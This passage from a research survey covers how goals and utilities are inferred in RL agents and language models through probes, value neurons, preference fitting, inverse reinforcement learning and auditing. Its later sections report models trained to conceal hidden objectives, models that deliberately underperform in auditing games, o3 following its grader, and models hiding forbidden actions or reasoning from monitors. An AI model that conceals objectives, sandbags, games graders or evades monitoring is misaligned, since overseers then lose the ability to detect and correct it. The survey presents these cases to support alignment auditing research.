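
The random directions gave results that varied widely between attempts, but the trained directions clearly did better. The agent uses these representations to decide where to go.

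Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that, like those in the Sokoban work, lacked a world model. The agents searched a large landscape for food and water while avoiding predators. They explored each new landscape in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. To test for memory and planning, the researchers tried to predict the agents' past and future positions from the networks' activations. But some of the agents had also been trained to report their own position, so accurate predictions would be less surprising for them.

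### How the Sokoban network plans

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the planning procedure in another network of the same design. The network's activations form 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers didn't need probes because many channels have a simple meaning. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the agent plans to push a box right from there.

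Of the 96 channels, 59 hold parts of planned paths. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped those channels from carrying over information from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Editing the box channels directly made the agent take a chosen alternative action 86% of the time, compared with 83% for edits based on probes. For the channels that represent the agent's own movements, direct edits worked 53% of the time and probe-based edits 21%. The probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

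The connections between channels consist of *kernels*, small grids of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square. They build a plan roughly as follows:

1. Kernels that respond to the appearance of boxes and targets switch on path channels in the squares next to them.
2. Other kernels extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker kernels add turns.
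3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation. The same extension kernels carry it back along a path that has hit an obstacle and erase the path, so another can take its place.
4. If a box still has several possible directions, each one suppresses the others until the strongest wins.
5. A last set of channels picks out the next move at the agent's own square and passes it to the output.

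Taufeeque and colleagues also used this explanation to improve the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. When they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, which makes long paths more stable, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level.

The extension kernels contain part of a world model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push. Richens and colleagues proved that a general agent's policy must contain such information, and researchers could read some of it from this network's weights.

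### What goal the plans serve

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a 2019 term for a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They also compare the path activations to a value function, because targets produce positive activation, obstacles produce negative activation, and the agent follows the strongest path.

If that is right, the learned values differ from the training reward. The reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, so a longer path should have a lower value, but the path activations don't reflect length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because paths grow at a fixed speed and the shorter one connects first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. Someone searching the network for a stored penalty of 0.1 per step would find nothing, even though the agent usually behaves as if it had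 one. Part of an agent's apparent goal may therefore not be stored anywhere in its network.

The rest of the goal, getting boxes onto targets, is easier to connect to specific parts. Several channels record where the targets are, and the kernels in the first step start paths there. But recording where the targets are doesn't amount to having the goal of putting boxes on them. Bush and colleagues' interventions don't settle this either, because they changed the agent's route and not its goal, and an intervention counted as successful only if the agent still solved the level.

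These experiments also do not show how the goal would generalise. As with the coin, something else, such as the colour of the target squares, may always have accompanied the reward in training. To find out, researchers would need levels in which that colour and the reward do not occur together. Bush and colleagues found signs of plans even in levels from which they had removed the agent, so that nothing could push the boxes, which suggests that the procedure is fairly automatic.

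### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar representations in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave the model a maze as text, told it which square was the goal, and asked for one move at a time. The model wrote out some reasoning before each move.

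Every move was optimal in mazes without walls, compared with 67% of moves in the most complicated mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. The model also handled an intermediate goal well, always fetching a key when a locked door blocked the way. But it also collected keys that had no use. It picked one up in 17% of runs without a door, and when two routes were equally short and only one had a key, it collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its behavior resembles the goals that persisted in Brown and Young's agents.

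They then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. Using activations from just before the reasoning began, a small neural network correctly identified what was in each square about 75% of the time. It placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but its reconstruction of the walls was vague. A linear probe did much worse, so this information is harder to extract than the Sokoban plans. After the reasoning, the small network's accuracy fell to 60%.

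Other probes tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once.

| Prediction | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Before the reasoning, the best probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases, though guessing would succeed in about 0.1%. After the reasoning, predictions were better for sequences of up to four moves and worse for longer ones. The reasoning seems to replace a rough picture of the whole maze with a more definite choice of the next few moves.

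The reconstructed mazes might also explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model was heading for the goal but had the wrong location for something in the maze. Two things weaken this evidence: a blurry reconstruction makes some wrong moves look right by chance, and overall the real maze predicted the model's moves better than the reconstruction did (87% against 82.5%).

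Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's internal representation of the goal's position. They ran the model on a copy of the maze with the goal square moved, then pasted the resulting activations into the original run. This affected the model's choice only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either for the maze text or just before the model gave its answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the maze text is nearly the same as showing the model a different maze, so the result doesn't show where the model stores its goal.

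Because the goal was written in the prompt, probing for where the model represents the goal square can't show what the model would pursue without instructions.

### Neurons that predict success

A representation of how well things are going might be closer to a goal than a map is. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict from one layer's activations whether a language model would eventually answer a question correctly. They then removed the neurons (individual entries in the activation vector) to which the probe gave the least weight. The probe predicted success about as well with less than 1% of the neurons left, and Xu and colleagues call these *value neurons*.

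To see whether the model needs these neurons, they set the top 1% in a single layer to zero and tested the model on MATH500, a set of math problems. Its normal accuracy was 75.2%. The table shows its accuracy after they zeroed value neurons, random neurons, or neurons chosen by Wanda, an existing method for finding important parts of a network.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
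|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8%. Factual recall hardly changed, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. A probe trained on different answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons might also overlap with the few entries with unusually large activations, and zeroing those could damage the model for reasons unrelated to reward. The results on factual recall are evidence against general damage, but they are not decisive, because a solution to a mathematics problem takes many steps and an error in any of them can spoil the answer, while a factual question usually needs only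 a few words.

The neurons may also be tracking something simpler than value. When used to predict success before the model began its answer, they scored an average of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for one model it predicted success better than the value neurons did.

A model could predict its own success perfectly without having success as a goal, just as a bookmaker can forecast a match without caring who wins. The probe found neurons related to correct answers because Xu and colleagues trained it on correct answers, and a probe trained to predict long answers would probably find neurons related to length. Better evidence would come from testing whether the model raises the activity of its value neurons when it can do so without answering correctly. If it did, the prediction would be acting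 as a goal.

Xu and colleagues did build a system that uses such a prediction as a goal, but the part that acts on it lies outside the model. They found other neurons, which they called *dopamine neurons*, whose activity tracks how much each paragraph of reasoning changes the chance of success. A program had the model write four versions of the next paragraph, read these neurons with a probe, and kept the version with the highest reading, in effect using part of the model's own activity as a utility module. Average accuracy over three models was 72.3%, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative.

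### Swapping the goal

Wentworth hoped that researchers would one day find a general search process inside a trained network and set its target. If a network does plan towards a goal that it represents in one place, the experiment is easy to describe:

1. Record the activations that represent the goal while the agent pursues A.
2. Record them again while it pursues B.
3. Put the second recording into the network when it would normally pursue A.
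4. Check that the agent now pursues B competently, including from places where nobody made a recording.

The last step matters because an edit can change behaviour without changing the goal. If researchers make a mouse's network represent the cheese as in the kitchen, the mouse may go to the kitchen, but it is still looking for cheese. If they had swapped the goal instead, the network would still represent the cheese's location correctly, but the mouse would go after something else.

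Most of the evidence so far concerns where a network represents its target to be. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in a maze-solving agent that tracked the position of the cheese, and could partly control where the agent went by editing them. The edits to GPT-OSS-20B also moved a goal square, but worked only when they covered every layer. Bush and colleagues steered their agent more reliably, but changed only its route to the same goal. None of these experiments took an agent that had learned to seek one kind of outcome and made it competently seek another.

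The Sokoban network gives some idea of what that would take. If someone wanted it to push boxes into corners instead, the kernels that extend paths and retreat from walls would still be useful, because they describe how boxes move. The kernels that start paths at targets, and the signals that stop paths there, serve only the old goal and would need replacing. Wentworth and his critic disagreed about whether a search's shortcuts depend on the environment or on the goal, and this small network seems to have both kinds.

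### Interpretability at the end of 2026

Taufeeque and colleagues could explain so much of their network because it is small and plays a game with simple rules. Nobody has a similar explanation of a leading language model, and the largest research groups have become less ambitious about finding one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to working on problems where it could measure progress.

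Anthropic described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks down into readable parts and describing how the parts interact, with sparse autoencoders as a main tool. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months.

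One reason to look for goals inside a network is that developers have often been able to read a model's written reasoning to see what it is trying to do, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other reason is that models have misbehaved in practice, for example by attacking real computer systems or trying to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking at the time.

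Tools that translate a network's activity into words can help locate its goals. One is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It calculates how small changes in those layers would affect later ones, averaged over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into groups and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, this version more reliably revealed the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

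Such a tool might show that a model was processing information about its grader while it repaired a program. That would be valuable evidence about one decision, but it wouldn't show whether the model was trying to please the grader or had only detected it, or what the model would pursue without the grader. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor deployed models, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

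## Inferring a utility function from an agent's choices

Researchers can also record an agent's choices and work out which utility function would explain them. This works on any model that answers questions, even if only the company that built it can see its weights. But a good fit doesn't prove that the agent contains a utility function, because the method can also produce one for an agent that doesn't.

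### Utilities from paired choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each model which event it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked most questions ten times with the events in each order, since models often answer the same question differently.

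To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then Φ(*d*), with

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

Here Φ(*d*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *d*. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

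Suppose a language model chooses the kayak over $10 in 69% of its answers, and lower poverty over the kayak in 93%. For simplicity, let every variance be 0.5, which makes the denominator 1. Since Φ(0.5) is 0.69 and Φ(1.5) is 0.93, the kayak's utility is 0.5 higher than that of the $10, and lower poverty's is 1.5 higher than the kayak's. Only differences in utility matter, so we can set the $10 to 0, which puts the kayak at 0.5 and lower poverty at 2. With these utilities, the model would choose lower poverty over the $10 in 98% of answers, because Φ(2) is 0.98. If it usually chooses the $10 instead, its preferences form a cycle, and no three utilities can reproduce them.

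Gambles provide another check on the numbers. A gamble with a 25% chance of lower poverty and a 75% chance of $10 has an expected utility of 0.5, so the language model should be indifferent between it and the kayak. In the experiments, the utilities of gambles were closer to their expected utilities in more capable models.

If a model had a fixed but random preference for each pair, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. In the largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models.

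They then looked for the utilities inside the networks by training linear probes on a model's activations as it read a single outcome. For large models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. But as with the value neurons, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use as a goal.

Finally, they tried to change a model's utilities. They had Llama 3.3 70B play six American citizens for each question, with profiles based on census data, and trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to match the citizens' votes. Its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The new questions used the same 373 outcomes as the training questions, so the test measured generalisation to new pairs more than to new outcomes. The trained model's political preferences also moved away from their earlier bias, which suggests a somewhat wider effect.

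### Whose preferences these are

A language model could produce a consistent ranking just by judging which event most people would call better. The same weights can also support very different utility functions, depending on the character the prompt calls for. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as particular politicians, the utilities it expressed as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it expressed as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but 0.13 with those it expressed as Donald Trump. The default assistant's utilities still matter because people use that character, but a good fit to its choices doesn't show that the network has those utilities apart from the character.

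The wording of the question can also change the character, though less obviously. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors and relabelled the options. They also inserted questions into long records of programming work. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities remained highly correlated across these variations.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, instead varied the task during which models made their choices. They asked five models to choose between the same outcomes with no task, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet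 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

These results are compatible because rephrasing a question doesn't usually change what kind of text the model is writing, whereas a new task does. Trhlik and colleagues also found that asking the question without a task gave the second most unusual rankings of the five, so it isn't a neutral baseline. Anyone who wants to predict how a model will choose while writing news articles should measure its utilities in that setting.

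Consistency also depends on the form of the answer. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate a person's preferences numerically. Someone who would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The models' estimates broke rules like this often enough that no single utility function could represent them faithfully. These were judgments about other people's preferences, but many proposed assistants would choose actions by fitting a utility function to such judgments.

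### Ties and exchange rates

When asked to choose between two outcomes, some models answer "A" to hard questions whichever outcome comes first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this reflects indifference under a forced choice, though critics could read it as a sign that the model has no preference for the fitted utilities to describe. Averaging the answers over both orders turns them into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting other choices.

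The improvement supports their reply, but a model that cannot compare two outcomes would give the same answers as one that values them equally. A small bonus could tell the two apart. If the model values a kayak and a horse equally, adding $10 to the kayak should make it choose the kayak, but if it can't compare them, the $10 may make no difference.

Another approach models mistakes separately from preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a utility function to language models' answers on a range of standard economic tests, allowing for some random choices. It also compares the result with preferences inferred from strategic games. A single utility function that fits both would be better evidence of the models' preferences than one that fits only the test answers.

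The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* is about human lives. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such exchange rates by fitting a curve to the utility of *N* lives in each country:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b.$$

If two countries have the same *a*, equal utility requires $N_1/N_2 = e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$. An exchange rate of ten to one corresponds to a gap of 2.3*a* between their *b* values. If the model's choices depend little on the number of lives, *a* is small, and even a slight preference for one country produces an extreme exchange rate.

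*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether the result came from forcing a choice. When GPT-4o could give a neutral answer, it consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny a bias when asked directly and still show it across many choices. The findings can both be true, since the neutral answer is a better guide to what GPT-4o will do when it can treat people equally, and the forced choice is more relevant when it has to decide whom to help first. Even then, the exact rate would mean little, because Trhlik and colleagues found that such trade-offs also vary with context. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest utility ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

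### From answers to actions

An agent that planned with these utilities would act to bring about the outcomes it preferred. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence of this, but only in answers to open-ended questions about imaginary situations, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when the result could bring about an outcome they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, and the fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant proposal, an incident report or a translation for a competition. If the text won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving 1,000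 people from a terminal illness. Other language models judged the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake. In the table, 50% means that the change made no difference.

| Change to the prompt | Texts written with the change that won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome in place of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to work hard | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer in place of "skilled" | 61.2% |
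| A harmful outcome in place of none | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when urged to and worse for harmful causes, so they evidently had room to improve and did not simply ignore the sponsor. Yet the prospect of an outcome they preferred had no measurable effect on their essays, even when they had time to reason first. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models available, and a model may not have believed that its essay would save anyone. Still, the result is strong evidence against treating fitted utilities as general motives.

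Fitted preferences do better at predicting which task a model will take on. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as alphabetizing words. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Having an unwelcome answer lowered a question's score by 310 points on the Elo scale (a rating system from chess), enough for models to pass it over about 86% of the time in a choice that would otherwise be even. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, as in *Utility Engineering*.

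Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences have no obvious source in training, which often rewards models for doing tedious work. The finding matters for agents that choose their own subtasks, because an agent could neglect an unwelcome question without giving a dishonest answer. According to Zhou and Ackerman, an earlier experiment by Katarina Slama and colleagues had similarly mixed results. Models' preferences predicted what advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but did not reliably predict how well they performed a task.

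A planner with a utility module would use the same function to choose a task and to decide how to carry it out. Language models don't appear to use a single function for both. A utility function fitted to one kind of choice is therefore evidence about that kind of choice, and researchers have to test any wider claim separately.

### Reconstructing a training reward

A questionnaire covers only the outcomes that researchers thought to include. Inverse reinforcement learning can start instead from the text a model normally writes.

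Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt with two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to reconstruct that reward by training a single linear layer on the original model's activations. The layer had to score non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin, with a larger penalty for putting a pair in the wrong order.

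The reconstructed rewards classified 84% of sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues also used these rewards to train fresh copies of the models. The table shows the estimated probability of toxic output on one set of prompts.

| Model | Before training | Original reward | Reconstructed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
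| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The match for the larger model is weak evidence, because the original reward had hardly reduced that model's toxicity. The reconstruction also used sentences from a dataset with toxicity labels, so the researchers had supplied much of the answer. The larger model's reconstructed reward classified sentences slightly better than the original did. A faithful copy would have shared the original's mistakes, so the layer had probably learned about toxicity from the sentences, not just about the reward.

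Eight reconstructions of the reward from the same training run separated toxic from non-toxic text with similar success, but some mainly penalised toxicity and others mainly rewarded its absence. This is an example of partial identifiability. Joselowitz and colleagues see it as a strength because it gives developers several plausible rewards to choose from, but an auditor can't tell from them what the model's reward actually was.

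### Keeping track of uncertainty

The Alignment Auditor, which Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, developed from this work, keeps a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. For each prompt, it compares text $o^+$ from the trained model with text $o^-$ from the model before training. A reward function with weights θ scores a text by $\theta\cdot\phi(o)$, where φ(*o*) is a fixed vector of the language model's activations. The probability of each set of weights, given the data *D*, is

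$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_i \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta\cdot[\phi(o_i^+)-\phi(o_i^-)]\big).$$

The prior *p*(θ) treats all features alike, σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, and α controls how consistently the trained model's text should score higher. Weights are plausible if they usually give the trained model's text the higher score. The system processes the data in five rounds, using the distribution from each round as the prior for the next.

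Bou and colleagues tested this on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, again using toxicity as the known reward. The trained model's text scored higher than the earlier model's under the inferred reward 75.2% of the time for Llama 3.2 1B and 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the known reward was for helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

The distribution narrowed with each round, but that didn't necessarily make it more accurate. For Llama 3.2 1B, fitting in a single round gave 76.0% accuracy, slightly better than five rounds. Bou and colleagues call the narrowing dramatic because the log determinant of the covariance matrix, a measure of the distribution's overall variance, fell from −196 to −897. But if the reward has one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's activation vectors, the typical uncertainty of each weight fell by only about 16%.

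The system also treats the weights as independent to make the calculation manageable. Suppose training always removed insults and exclamation marks together. The data would show that the reward penalises at least one of them, but not which. A distribution with independent weights can't represent this "one or the other" uncertainty, so it can make the answer look more certain than it is.

The uncertainty is still useful for detecting unfamiliar text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the uncertainty of the reward identified the affected outputs with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58. Uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Some of that correlation follows from the formula, because with independent weights the variance of a text's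 reward is

$$\operatorname{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\phi_i(o)^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is now the uncertainty of weight *i*. The features have an average of zero on the training data, so the sum grows as a text moves away from that average. A high value warns an auditor that the inferred reward may not apply. A low value doesn't show that the reward is right, since a bias shared by all the training texts would look familiar.

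As a last check, Bou and colleagues retrained the original model on the average inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text and became about as non-toxic as the model trained on the original reward. Retraining is a more demanding test than classification because it pushes the model to exploit errors in the reward. But it shows only that the inferred reward can reproduce one behaviour, which a different reward might also reproduce. Bou and colleagues could also compare their results with a known original reward, which the auditor of a commercial model usually can't do.

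### Hunting for planted objectives

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden objective and another group tries to find it. Because the first group knows the objective, it can score the second group's findings.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a language model on 52 false claims about the biases of reward models, such as that these models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide what it had learned. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the auditing teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

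Diff Mining is a quick way to find clues in such a model. It compares the model with its earlier version on ordinary text that has nothing to do with the objective:

1. Give both versions the start of about 1,000 web pages, and record the score that each assigns to every possible next token, for the first 30 positions on each page.
2. At each position, subtract the earlier version's scores from the later version's, and keep the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
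3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and show the auditor the most frequent ones.

The method can detect changes that never appear in the model's writing. If training raises the chance of "chocolate" in an unrelated sentence from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the word will still almost never appear, but its score will rise by about 4.6.

Kocher and colleagues applied this to a public copy of the game's model, based on Llama 3.3 70B. The list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. Several of the highest-ranked tokens were forms of "AI", a clue to what the biases had in common. Spanish and multilingual text produced words for colours, which relate to a bias about answers in Spanish.

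These tokens only hint at the model's objectives. One can't tell from the word "chocolate" whether the model likes chocolate, avoids it or believes that a grader rewards it. Matching "math" or "Tech" to a bias is also easier with the list of biases at hand. In separate tests on models with other hidden training topics, an AI auditor identified the topic more accurately when it had the list of tokens, but Kocher and colleagues did not run a similar test on the model with 52 biases.

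### Objectives that nobody planted

Auditors would probably be worse at finding an objective that arose by itself than they are at finding the ones in these games. Julian Minder and colleagues argue that models with narrow extra training are unrealistically easy to detect, because the training leaves strong traces of its subject. Kocher and colleagues partly addressed this by diluting the special training data with up to twice as much ordinary text. Diff Mining still found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method.

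Dilution makes a planted objective fainter, but it still differs from an unplanted one in other ways. The chocolate bias has an obvious keyword because its training documents discuss chocolate. A tendency to please graders, learned from rewards on thousands of unrelated tasks, may have no such keyword. It would also develop alongside many useful skills, so a comparison with an earlier version of the model would also pick up everything else the model had learned since. And if the tendency began before that earlier version, the comparison might miss it altogether.

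In a real audit, there may also be nothing to find. Another 2025 game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, included harmless decoys. According to Kocher and colleagues, the auditors had to distinguish two models that deliberately underperformed from three that did not, and classified only one of the five correctly.

Failures in these games are more informative than successes, since a method that misses a planted objective can't be relied on to find a subtler one. Such a method can occasionally still find an objective that arose in training, because an objective reinforced on every task may affect behaviour more widely than 52 scattered biases do. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 tended to follow its grader, although nobody had planted that objective. Their experiment needed a specific suspicion to test, but it could have proved the suspicion wrong. Researchers can test a utility function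 fitted to past choices in the same way, by using it to predict what a model will do when its supposed goal and its usual habits would lead to different choices.
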